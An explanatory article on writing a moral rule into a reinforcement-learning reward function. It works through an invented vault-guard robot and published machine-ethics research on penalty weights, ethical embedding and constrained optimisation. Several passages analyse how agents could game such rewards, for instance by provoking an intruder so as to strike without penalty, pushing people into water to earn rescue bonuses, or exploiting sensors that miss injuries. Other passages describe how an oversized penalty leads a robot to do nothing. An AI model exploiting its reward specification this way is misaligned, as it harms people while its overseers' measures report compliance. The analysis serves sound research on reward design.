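# Writing a moral rule into a hand-designed reward function, and what it costs in task performance

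## How a moral rule becomes a number in a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The formula that calculates the reward is called the reward function, and in many projects a person writes it by hand. A designer who wants the agent to follow a moral rule, such as a ban on injuring people, can add a term that subtracts reward whenever the agent breaks the rule.

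Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to make autonomous systems behave ethically, alter the reward function more often than any other part of the learning system. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, sorted the literature up to the start of 2024 by which part each paper altered. They list 22 papers for the reward function and eight for the next most common choice.

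The added term can lower task performance, because an agent that gives up a forbidden action also gives up whatever that action was good for. How much performance drops depends on the agent's alternatives and on the size of the number the designer chose.

### States, actions, rewards

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (where the agent is and what is around it) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a delivery.

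*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis, gives a small example in which a delivery robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. In the simplest version, the state is the robot's position, the actions are the four directions of movement, and the reward is +1 on reaching the destination and 0 everywhere else. If there are people on the bridge, a collision can push someone into dangerous water. The reward function doesn't depend on what happens to them, so they matter only insofar as they slow the robot down.

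How much does slowness matter? Most reward functions come with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. The total that the agent tries to maximise, called the return, is then

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a final reward of 1: an agent that gets there in 15 steps collects 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps collects 0.84. If waiting for a pedestrian to clear the bridge takes two steps, patience costs the delivery robot about 0.02. That is very little, but there is nothing to set against it, so the best policy under this formula is to push through.

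### The weighted sum

The usual repair is to add terms for the things that the task reward ignores:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for doing the task. Each $f$ is a moral feature, a measurable quantity that represents a moral concern, and each $w$ is a moral weight, which sets how much the feature counts relative to the task reward. It is convenient to let $f_1$ be −1 at a step where the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so that the weight is positive and a larger weight means a harsher penalty. A second feature might cover injuries to bystanders, or a duty to help.

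Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) work out a full formula of this kind in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They split a moral value into norms, which forbid or require actions, and an evaluation of how praiseworthy each action is. Breaking a norm scores −1, a highly praiseworthy act scores +1, and a blameworthy but permitted act scores 0, to avoid restricting the agent further. They multiply the sum of these scores by a single ethical weight and add the result to the task reward.

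The test case is a "public civility" game in which an agent on its way to work finds garbage in its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which hurts another agent if that agent is standing there, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent earns 20 for reaching the destination and loses 1 for every other step. Hitting the other agent scores −1 and using the bin scores +1. With an ethical weight of 1, hurting someone therefore reduces the total reward by the same amount as arriving one step late. Few people would accept that trade-off, and the purpose of the weight is to make the penalty larger.

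Doubling every number in the formula doesn't change which policy is best, so only the ratio between the terms matters. A moral weight is therefore an exchange rate between the rule and the task. Someone who believes that one must never hurt another person to save time has no exchange rate in mind, but the designer still has to choose one. Dargasz makes the related complaint that, whatever moral theory the designer started from, teaching ethics through rewards fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an act make it right or wrong.

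### A guard at a vault

The guard robot in this example is invented, as are the numbers. The robot must keep a threat actor, a person who is attacking or about to attack, out of a vault. Its moral rule is "do not harm the threat actor". The robot chooses one of five options, and then the episode ends.

| Option | Chance of keeping the threat actor out | Chance of harming the threat actor |
|---|---|---|
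| Strike | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Restrain | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Push back | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Lock the doors | 0.70 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

Let $R_{\text{task}}$ be 1 if the threat actor stays out and 0 if not, and let $f_1$ be −1 if the threat actor comes to harm and 0 if not. When the weight $w_1$ on $f_1$ is zero, the robot learns to strike, because striking has the highest task reward in the first column, 0.95. Locking the doors and standing still both follow the rule, but locking the doors fails to keep the threat actor out three times in ten, and standing still does nothing to keep the threat actor out.

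The middle rows show why the designer needs numbers and not just a ranking. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a value as a ranking of states of affairs by desirability, and a reward as a number that expresses that desirability. Everyone might agree on the ranking here, with a safe vault and nobody hurt as the best outcome and a lost vault and somebody hurt as the worst. But the ranking doesn't determine whether 15 extra points of success are worth a one-in-five chance of an injury, which is the choice between restraining the threat actor and locking the doors. That depends on the size of $w_1$, and a little arithmetic gives the value at which the answer changes.

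### From a sentence to code

Someone must first turn the rule "do not harm the threat actor" into a quantity that a computer can evaluate at every step.

The first choice is whom the rule protects. Rules for armed systems usually protect civilians, Swoboda and Lauwaert's standard example of people who are not legitimate targets. The guard's rule protects the attacker, so a feature that registers only injuries to bystanders would miss every case the rule is about. The closest published work, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley's *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), needed separate rules for separate groups. Its agents play Craftax, a survival game, where one rule protects harmless creatures (cows, bats and snails) and another limits force against hostile ones. The game stores each creature's type in memory, but a robot in a real building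 would have to identify the attacker from camera images, and would misapply the rule when it got this wrong. A penalty that covered everyone equally would avoid this particular problem.

Next, the designer has to define harm as an event. In the two Craftax rules the event is a death, so the agent gets no penalty for a blow that only wounds a creature. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of moral dilemmas laid out on grids and tracks, subtracts reward when an agent is "newly harmed", which avoids penalizing the same injury again at every later step. Neither definition transfers easily to the vault, where the designer must decide whether a bruise or confinement counts as harm. If holding someone down is itself a harm, the 0.2 in the "restrain" row becomes 1.0, and restraint looks much worse than pushing back. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI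 Agents*, consider a general definition of harm for open-ended robots an unsolved problem, because harm means different things in different settings.

The event also needs a detector, and the obvious choice can be wrong. Craftax already has achievement flags, but each one switches on when the player first kills a given type of creature and then stays on, so a penalty tied to these flags would apply only to the first cow killed. Singh and colleagues instead compare the creatures present before and after each step, and they tested this detector on a policy that never attacks and on one that always does. It still misses a kill if a new creature appears in the same memory slot within the step, and during training a step that kills two creatures gets the same penalty as a step that kills one. These errors are small, but the detector can read the simulation's state exactly, whereas the guard robot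 would have to rely on force sensors and perhaps a medical report the next morning.

Reporting a violation late also lowers the weight of the moral rule, because discounting shrinks later penalties just as it shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 10 that arrives 15 steps after the blow counts as 8.6 when the agent chooses its action, and one that arrives 100 steps later counts as about 3.7.

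The designer also chooses whether the penalty applies to each event or once per episode. With a per-event penalty, ten injuries reduce the reward ten times as much as one. A per-episode penalty is the same however many people the robot injures, so after the first injury it no longer discourages further ones. A designer can also leave some amount unpenalized. A third Craftax rule, about over-harvesting, lets the agent cut eight units of wood per episode and counts each further unit as a violation.

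Singh and colleagues subtract 10 points for a violation and test three conditions: the episode ends at the first violation, it ends at the fourth, or play continues. Ending the episode changes the effective penalty. An agent that could still have earned points loses those too, so the total penalty is larger than 10. In a task that subtracts points for every step, ending early could instead spare the agent later deductions.

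The designer must also choose the size of the moral term. The 10 points in Craftax compare with roughly 37 that an agent without moral terms earns in an episode. In *MoralityGym*, reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward, a new harm subtracts 100, and an ordinary step subtracts 0.1, so one harm cancels one success and counts as much as a thousand steps of delay. Users can change all of these settings, and the moral rule does not determine the number 100. Dargasz uses the term "ethical hyper-parameter" for the thresholds that determine when an agent has fulfilled a duty well enough, and argues that programmers should not set them alone, because the choice is normative as well as technical. That description seems to fit moral weights just as well, though designers often set them by trial and error.

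### What the rule leaves undecided

Even after a designer has answered all these questions, the sentence stating the rule leaves more undecided than it seemed to. Dargasz found a basic ambiguity in the bridge example. The reward function penalised the robot only for the harm itself, when it actually pushed someone off. A "moral judge", a software stand-in for human feedback, took the same duty to forbid the risk, so that the robot should stay off the bridge while anyone else was on it. In the guard example, restraint violates the rule one time in five under the first reading and every time under the second.

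Self-defence is harder to encode. If the threat actor turns on a human colleague, the rule taken literally still penalises the robot for striking. The designer can write an exception that keeps $f_1$ at 0 whenever the threat actor was about to injure someone, but the code then needs a way to detect an imminent injury, and the robot scores higher in situations where that detector fires. A robot could crowd an intruder until the intruder swings at somebody, then strike without penalty, with a 0.95 chance of success. Training might never find this strategy, but the formula would reward it.

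Most people would probably add that defensive force has to be proportionate. No published experiment appears to train a guard under exactly the rule in the example, though something close to an experiment on proportionality exists. The scenarios that Vishwanath and colleagues catalogue include no guard facing an attacker, and the nearest is a "vegan" Pac-Man, for whom eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Singh and colleagues come closer with a Craftax rule called Proportional Force, under which killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation and any closer kill counts as defensive.

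Distance is easy to compute but is a poor proxy for threat. As they acknowledge, an agent that kills a distant archer in the middle of an attack has, by this definition, struck first. The opposite error is also possible, because the rule permits attacking a nearby creature that poses no danger. The rule also does not test whether less force would have been enough. That test would be hard to add, because a detector registers only what happened and cannot measure what a gentler action would have achieved.

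The table leaves out harm by omission. If the threat actor falls from a window ledge and lies bleeding outside, the "stand still" row still shows zero, because the table counts only injuries that the robot causes. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which Tennant and colleagues use as a running example, also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, but "do not harm", read plainly, does not. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024) separates the two duties in the bridge scenario, where the robot ought not to push people into the water and ought to save those who have fallen in. The duties conflict when somebody is drowning and somebody else is standing in the way. A weighted sum would represent them as two features with two weights, and the ratio of $w_1$ to $w_2$ would determine which duty the robot follows, even if the designer had never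 considered the conflict.

A duty to help is also awkward to express as a reward. Under the scheme of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the agent loses a point whenever a required action is available and it does something else. Dargasz rewards rescues, but only when the scene changes from having people in the water to having none. Dargasz thinks that rewarding each person's rescue, though it looks more natural, would probably have taught the robot to push people in so that it could pull them out. A guard that earned points for first aid would likewise have an incentive to injure people.

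Finally, the robot may contribute to harm that someone else inflicts. Suppose it locks the doors, and an armed human guard arrives and shoots the trapped intruder. If $f_1$ is computed from the robot's own force sensors, the robot receives no penalty, even if its policy is to trap people for others to shoot. If $f_1$ counts any injury to the threat actor, whoever caused it, the robot is penalized for other people's decisions and could learn to shield the intruder from the police. A feature between these two would have to measure how much the robot's action contributed to the injury, which is much harder to compute than a contact force.

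### Why write it by hand at all

Given these difficulties, a designer might prefer to learn the reward from people, mainly by one of two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rank examples of the system's behaviour, and a second model is trained on those judgements to produce the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain how people were observed to act. The advantage of both methods is that nobody has to define harm. Tennant and colleagues point out that feedback training has made language models less toxic without anyone having to spell out what toxicity means in every possible sentence.

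Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that a reward learned from observed behaviour contains no explicit statement of the moral norms and aligns the agent with human habits, which may not be ethical. They think this matters most for norms that an agent must always keep, such as a robot never stealing what it was sent to buy. Tennant and colleagues add that learned rewards come without guarantees, that agents can still exploit flaws in them, and that the people who give the feedback disagree with one another. They class a hand-written moral reward as a hybrid, because a person states the principle and the agent learns by experience how to act on it. Dargasz, after designing the rescue reward by hand, suggests instead learning the reward from the same human judges who correct the agent's reasoning.

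The main argument for writing the reward by hand is therefore that people can inspect it. Anyone who reads the guard's reward function can see that $f_1$ ignores confinement, or that an injury is penalized half as much as a lost vault, and can object before the robot goes on duty. A learned reward model has no line where a reader could find such choices. For a task as small as the guard's, a reader can even use the formula and the table to predict which of the five options the robot will learn.

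## How the size of the penalty decides between the rule and the task

Suppose the guard robot earns 10 points for keeping the threat actor out of the vault and loses $w$ points if the threat actor is harmed. The expected reward of an option is then 10 times its chance of success, minus $w$ times its chance of harm.

| Option | Expected reward | At $w = 1$ | At $w = 5$ | At $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
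| Strike | $9.5 - w$ | 8.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Restrain | $8.5 - 0.2w$ | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Push back | $7.5 - 0.1w$ | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Lock the doors | $7$ | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Stand still | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that has learned the best policy picks the largest number in the column, so it strikes at $w = 1$, restrains at $w = 5$ and locks the doors at $w = 10$. It switches from striking to restraining where the two tie, at $9.5 - w = 8.5 - 0.2w$, which gives $w = 1.25$. Restraining and locking the doors tie at $w = 7.5$. As the weight passes these two points, the success rate falls from 95% to 85% and then to 70%, and the chance of harm falls from 100% to 20% and then to zero.

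Raising the penalty weight from 1.3 to 7.4 does not change the robot's behaviour, but the next small increase lowers its success rate by 15 percentage points. Anyone tuning the weight by trial and error should expect this pattern, because the robot chooses among only a few options.

### The critical weight

How large must the weight be before the robot keeps the rule? Write $T_i$ for the task reward of option $i$ and $h_i$ for its chance of harm, and let $T_0$ be the task reward of the best harmless option, which here is 7. The robot prefers the harmless option when $T_0 > T_i - w h_i$. Rearranging this for $w$, and requiring it to hold for every harmful option, gives the critical weight:

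$$w^* = \max_i \frac{T_i - T_0}{h_i}$$

Each fraction is the task reward an option gains per unit of added harm. It is 2.5 for striking, 5 for pushing back and 7.5 for restraining, so the critical weight is 7.5. If even the safest option carried some risk $h_0$, the denominator would be $h_i - h_0$. In a longer task, $T$ and $h$ become expected totals over an episode, and the comparison is between whole policies instead of single actions.

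Restraint sets the critical weight, even though striking is by far the most violent option. Striking gains 2.5 points but harms someone every time, whereas restraint gains 1.5 points and harms someone one time in five. A designer who chose a penalty just large enough to stop the robot from hitting people would set it a little above 2.5, and the robot would wrestle them to the ground instead. Rare harms can push the critical weight much higher. If a sixth option raised the success rate from 70% to 71% and injured one person in a thousand, the robot would choose it over locking the doors at any weight below 100.

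Singh and colleagues estimate the same kind of ratio for their Craftax rules. One more violation is worth about 2.5 points of game score under the rule against killing harmless creatures and about 1.1 under the rule against over-harvesting wood. Their penalty of 10 is well above both averages, although a violation may gain much more than the average at particular moments.

The critical weight also depends on facts that have little to do with morality. Suppose the designer chooses $w = 8$, and the robot's success rate at restraining people then rises from 85% to 87%. The critical weight rises to 8.5, and the robot stops locking the doors. Dargasz raises this as a general worry about weighing moral objectives by expected reward. An agent might reverse its priorities when the chance that someone drowns at each step goes from 0.10 to 0.11, a change few people would consider morally significant.

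### Why keeping the rule costs anything

The robot that locks the doors earns 7 points for the task, and a robot without the moral rule earns 9.5. The difference of 2.5 points is the cost of compliance, which is how much task return (the total reward for the task alone) an agent loses by keeping the rule. This calculation doesn't include the penalty weight $w$. Raising $w$ from 8 to 80 changes neither the robot's behaviour nor its success rate. Lowering it to 5 recovers 1.5 points, but an injury then occurs in every fifth encounter.

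So the loss exists because the best harmless option is worse at the task than striking. The robot's options fix the trade-off, and the weight only selects a point on it. Such trade-offs are usually described in terms of dominance. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Locking the doors dominates standing still because both are harmless but only locking the doors protects the vault. The other four options are all on the front because each does better on success than every gentler option.

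Pushing back is on the Pareto front, but it is not the best option at any weight, because restraint scores higher below $w = 10$ and locking the doors scores higher above $w = 5$. A designer who wanted that option would need another method, such as a limit on the rate of harm.

The same pattern appears in Craftax, a much larger environment. When Singh and colleagues varied the penalty weight a hundredfold, the agents moved along a single curve of average game score against average violations. Agents trained with their three other methods fell on the same curve.

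Suppose better doors are installed, and locking them keeps the threat actor out 95% of the time. Locking is then worth 9.5 and striking is worth $9.5 - w$, so the robot locks the doors at any positive weight. Complying loses no task points, and the Pareto front shrinks to a single option. If the doors worked 96% of the time, the robot would lock them even without a moral term. Doors that work 80% of the time reduce the points lost by complying from 2.5 to 1.5, and the critical weight from 7.5 to 2.5.

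In Craftax, the rule against killing distant hostile creatures was meant to forbid something agents would be tempted to do. But agents without any moral term broke it only about once in 70,000 steps, so a penalty had almost nothing to change. This was unintentionally close to the case where following the rule doesn't reduce task performance.

This suggests that a designer who thinks a moral rule reduces task success too much should look first at the agent's alternatives. Adjusting the penalty's weight can only trade success against harm at the rates in the table, whereas a better alternative improves one without worsening the other.

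### Penalties that are too large

Any weight above 7.5 makes the robot lock the doors, so in theory a weight of a million is fine. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, for a broad class of control problems, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy respect the safety constraint, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. The guard robot fits this pattern, since locking the doors is worth 7 points at both $w = 8$ and $w = 8{,}000{,}000$.

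A large penalty causes trouble while the robot is still learning. If the robot operates the doors clumsily early in training, and 5% of its attempts to lock them catch the threat actor's arm, each attempt is worth $7 - 0.05w$ on average. When $w$ is above 140, this is negative, and standing still, worth 0, becomes the best option. At $w = 200$, the robot loses an average of 3 points per attempt and learns not to use the doors.

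The accident rate would probably have dropped with practice, but a robot that has learned to stand still gets very little practice. How badly it gets stuck depends on how it explores. Many learning algorithms take a random action some fraction of the time, so the robot would still try the doors occasionally and might eventually learn that they are safe. But if the penalty is very large, each further accident during those trials greatly lowers the robot's estimate of the value of trying the doors.

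If the 5% accident rate were permanent, standing still would be the only harmless option, and it would maximize the reward at any penalty weight $w$ above $7 / 0.05 = 140$. A robot that stood still would then be following the formula correctly rather than failing to learn. Real doors always carry some risk, and even at one accident in a thousand, the robot gives up above $w = 7000$. A large enough penalty for harm therefore seems to lead a robot in the physical world to do nothing, almost regardless of the task.

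With the clumsy robot, the useful penalty weights lie in a window from 10 to 140, where the robot locks the doors. Below 10 it restrains people, and above 140 it does nothing. Penalizing inaction, for example by subtracting 5 points whenever the threat actor gets in, only rescales the problem and leaves the designer no better off. It increases the gap between success and failure from 10 points to 15, which multiplies both ends of the window by 1.5. Making the doors safer does widen the window, because it raises the upper end and reduces the lower one.

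This gives designers a reason to look for the smallest penalty that works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient one for tasks with many steps. In its set-up, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for good and loses $C$ at every step. Suppose a forbidden action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. At best, the agent collects the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then loses $C$ forever. After a safe action it can stay safe, and at worst it collects the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. The second outcome is better whenever

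$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a consequence 100 steps later requires a $C$ of about 1.7, and one 500 steps later requires about 151. The bound assumes the best case for the forbidden action and the worst case for the safe one, so a much smaller penalty may be enough.

*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state. It relates this penalty to the environment's diameter (roughly, how many steps the agent may need to get from one state to another) and its controllability (roughly, how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up somewhere unsafe). An agent can estimate the penalty as it learns. Massiani and colleagues note, however, that computing the exact minimum is often impossible.

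### Ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a procedure, which they call ethical embedding, for finding the smallest sufficient weight for a moral rule. In their reward, a single ethical weight $w_e$ multiplies both the penalties for breaking norms and the bonuses for praiseworthy acts.

The procedure starts by defining the behaviour the designer wants. An ethical policy never incurs a norm penalty and collects the largest possible total of praise. An ethical-optimal policy is an ethical policy that earns at least as much task reward as any other ethical policy. In the guard example, with no bonuses, locking the doors and standing still are both ethical, but only locking the doors is ethical-optimal. This second definition therefore excludes a robot that keeps the rule by doing nothing when a harmless and more useful option exists.

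The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights.
2. Pick out the two policies on the hull with the highest moral totals. The highest is the ethical-optimal policy.
3. Find the weight at which the ethical-optimal policy overtakes the runner-up, and set $w_e$ slightly above it.

The third step is the same division as in the critical weight. It needs only one runner-up because every other policy on the hull already scores lower by that point. The first step matters because using the gentlest harmful option can give too low a weight. For the guard, that option is pushing back, and comparing it with locking the doors gives a weight of 5. At $w = 6$, however, the robot still restrains people, since restraint scores $8.5 - 1.2 = 7.3$. The algorithm discards pushing back because it isn't on the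 convex hull, then compares locking with restraint and gets a weight of 7.5.

In the public civility game, the hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task return | Moral total | Best when $w_e$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The unethical policy throws the garbage aside whoever is standing there. The regimented one never hits the other agent, but it seems to use the bin only about half the time, since it earns half the bonus. The ethical one always uses the bin. The last switch, from the regimented policy to the ethical one, happens at a weight of $(1.43 - 0.59)/(0.24 - 0.12) = 7$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent learned the ethical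 policy, and its returns settled within 1,500 episodes.

The large fall in task return, from 4.67 to 0.59, comes mostly from the discount factor, which is 0.7 in this game. The two returns match those of agents that arrive after three and five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same two-step delay would lower the return from 16.4 to 14.1. The ban on hitting people accounts for 3.24 points of the loss, and the demand to be as praiseworthy as possible accounts for the other 0.84.

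Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists. Their proof compares the ethical-optimal policy with each unethical policy. At zero weight, the unethical policy may have the higher total reward. But the ethical-optimal policy has the higher moral total, so its total reward is higher once the weight passes some threshold. Any weight above the largest of these thresholds is sufficient.

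Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, presents the method as a way of designing the environment instead of the agent. The finished reward function works with any ordinary learning algorithm that finds the best policy. Rodríguez Soto also applies the method to a conversational agent that runs surveys inside a game and must gather as much information as possible while asking its questions respectfully. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several ranked values. In its example of an autonomous vehicle, the learned behaviour depends on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and progress towards the vehicle's own goal.

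### Computing the weight in practice

As an independent check, Dargasz ran the algorithm on the delivery robot's bridge world. The sufficient weight was 0.53 if the robot always began in the same place and 3.56 over all possible states. The most demanding state had the robot right next to its delivery point, needing to turn back to save someone. This makes sense because the task reward has the most influence when it is one step away. With a weight of 3.45, slightly below the computed 3.56, the trained robot completed all 1,000 test deliveries, pushed nobody and carried out all 874 rescues that came up.

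The weight didn't carry over to other maps. Moving the spot where people fell in raised it from 1.95 to 2.2, and moving a stationary person from one bridge to the other raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. These differences are small, but each required a new computation and a newly trained agent. The computation also scales badly. It worked on seven-by-seven maps but exceeded a two-hour limit on a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four people.

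In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the earlier guarantees rest on strict assumptions, such as agents that observe the full state of the environment and learning that reaches the true optimum. They replace the exact calculation with a search. They test this on a game with more than $10^{64}$ states, in which five agents gather apples and each needs 40 to survive. Some gather so slowly that they depend on donations from the others. An agent gets a bonus for donating its surplus and a penalty for taking from the donation box when it already has enough.

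The researchers first trained the agents to put moral reward ahead of everything else, which gave a reference level of moral behaviour. They then retrained the agents with a weight of 5, halfway between 0 and 10, and checked whether the moral total came close to the reference. If it did, they searched the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half. After six rounds they settled on 2.5 for a population in which fast gatherers were a minority and 1.72 for one in which they were the majority. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns for only a marginal moral gain, which is evidence that excessive weights do damage in practice, even though the theory for perfect learners allows them. The search has no proof behind it, but it gives a usable weight where the exact method gives none.

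### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee assumes that an ethical policy exists, meaning one that keeps every norm and also collects as much praise as any policy could, including policies that break norms. In Dargasz's first map, the robot had time to wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person. Without that time, the policy with the most rescues would have pushed somebody, so no policy would have met both conditions. Raising the ethical weight $w_e$ wouldn't resolve the conflict, because it multiplies the penalty for pushing and the bonus for rescuing alike. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately leave genuine dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that such cases have good reasons on every side, so a machine's wrong choice does no more harm than a human's.

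People may not want the ethical-optimal policy. In another of Dargasz's maps, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route to them passes the delivery point. Most people would probably forgive the robot for dropping off the package on the way. The robot took the direct route because the weight is so large that no task reward can justify even a small delay to a rescue. When Dargasz placed it next to the delivery point, it walked around the delivery square, probably because a delivery ended the episode and with it any chance of earning the rescue bonus. The calculation of the weight did not prevent this.

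The most serious gap is a wrongly defined feature. The theorem applies to the moral total as the designer wrote it, even if that total measures the wrong thing. If the guard's harm feature records only injuries to bystanders, every option in the table has a recorded harm of zero. The robot then strikes however large the weight is, and striking counts as ethical-optimal.

A partly faulty detector is harder to notice. Suppose the sensors miss half of the injuries that restraint causes, so that the recorded chance of harm is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The critical weight then rises from 7.5 to 15. A designer who calculated it from the true figures and chose 10 to be safe would get a robot that restrains people, because restraint has an expected reward of 7.5 against 7 for the doors. The robot would injure one in five of the people it restrains. If the sensors miss all of these injuries, restraint is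 worth 8.5 at every weight, and a larger penalty rules out only the harms that the sensors detect.

A definition of harm can also be too broad. Suppose the designer counts any confinement as harm, and locking the doors traps the threat actor in a corridor. Striking, restraining and locking now violate the rule every time, and pushing people back violates it one time in ten. The robot strikes when the penalty weight is below about 2.2, pushes people back when it is between that and 75, and stands still when it is higher, so it doesn't lock the doors at any weight.

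## Limits, budgets and strict priorities in place of a weight

No weight makes the guard robot push the threat actor back, though a designer could have good reasons to want it to. Pushing back protects the vault more often than locking the doors does, and it injures people half as often as restraint. A simple chart shows why a weighted sum never selects this option.

### The option under the line

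On a chart with the chance of harm along the bottom and the success rate up the side, locking the doors is at 0 and 70%, and restraint is at 0.2 and 85%. Pushing back, at 0.1 and 75%, lies just below the straight line between them, which passes through 77.5% at that chance of harm. Finding the best weighted sum is like lowering a ruler onto the chart until it touches a point, with the weight setting the ruler's tilt. The ruler can touch the corners of the points' outer boundary, called the convex hull, but never a point below that boundary, such as pushing back.

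The robot can also reach points on the line by randomising. If it tosses a fair coin at each encounter, restraining on heads and locking the doors on tails, it succeeds 77.5% of the time and harms someone 10% of the time. Pushing back does harm equally often but succeeds less often, so it is no longer on the Pareto front once the robot may randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but may miss some if every policy must be deterministic.

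So how much the limit matters depends on whether a coin toss is acceptable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, points out that randomising is hard to justify in applications like autonomous driving, because nobody can explain it satisfactorily to a person it affects. The post also shows that ruling it out can greatly reduce the achievable reward in some problems. The guard would lose only 2.5 percentage points, and most people would probably accept that to avoid having to tell an intruder that his wrist was broken because of a coin toss.

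The same limit appears in practice. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learning agent tried 11 weight settings and still missed solutions in the dents of the front. Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an option by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome, found more of them, though not all. For the guard, the ideal is 9.5 task points and no harm. If an injury that is sure to happen counts as a shortfall of 15, pushing people back falls short by 2 points on the task and 1.5 on harm, so its score is 2. Locking the doors scores 2.5 and restraint scores 3. The lowest score wins, so the robot now pushes people back, but the designer had to pick the 15, and only values between 10 and 25 lead to this choice. Non-linear scores can also be hard to train on. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one attempt to use them made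 the learning signal too noisy.

### A limit, and a weight that adjusts itself

Instead of pricing harm, the designer can cap it. A constrained decision process asks for the policy with the highest task return among those that keep expected violations under a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi T(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) \le d$$

With $d = 0.1$, the best single option is pushing back, at 75%, and the best policy overall is the coin toss, at 77.5%. With $d = 0$, the robot locks the doors. The designer no longer has to work out a critical weight, but somebody has to choose $d$.

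The usual way to train such an agent brings the weight back in. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) uses the Lagrangian form of the problem,

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; T(\pi) - \lambda\,(H(\pi) - d)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty weight. The agent learns quickly with $\lambda$ nearly fixed, while the algorithm slowly raises $\lambda$ until the agent meets the limit. Singh and colleagues write the update as

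$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat H - d)$$

where $\hat H$ is the recent average number of violations and $\eta$ is a step size, and they keep $\lambda$ between zero and a ceiling.

Suppose the robot guard starts at $\lambda = 0$ with $d = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, and learns the best policy for the current $\lambda$ between updates. It first chooses to strike, which harms someone every time, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.9 per update. After two updates, $\lambda$ has passed 1.25 and the robot switches to restraint. The harm rate is now 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 per update until it passes 7.5, when the robot starts locking the doors. Harm drops to zero, $\lambda$ falls, and the robot returns to restraint. It then alternates between the two, spending about half its time on each over many updates. This matches the best policy within the harm limit on average, but the robot will use only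 one of the two options once training stops.

Finding the right multiplier doesn't fix this. At exactly 7.5, locking the doors, restraint and every mixture of the two score the same, so the reward doesn't favor the even mix. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of a constrained problem whose best policy no linear combination of rewards will produce. They make the multiplier part of what the agent observes, keep updating it after training, and prove that the agent then samples its actions from the optimal policy. A guard built this way would treat each intruder partly based on what happened to earlier ones. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, also prove that no reward function that stays the same over time can express a broad class of problems that includes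 constrained ones.

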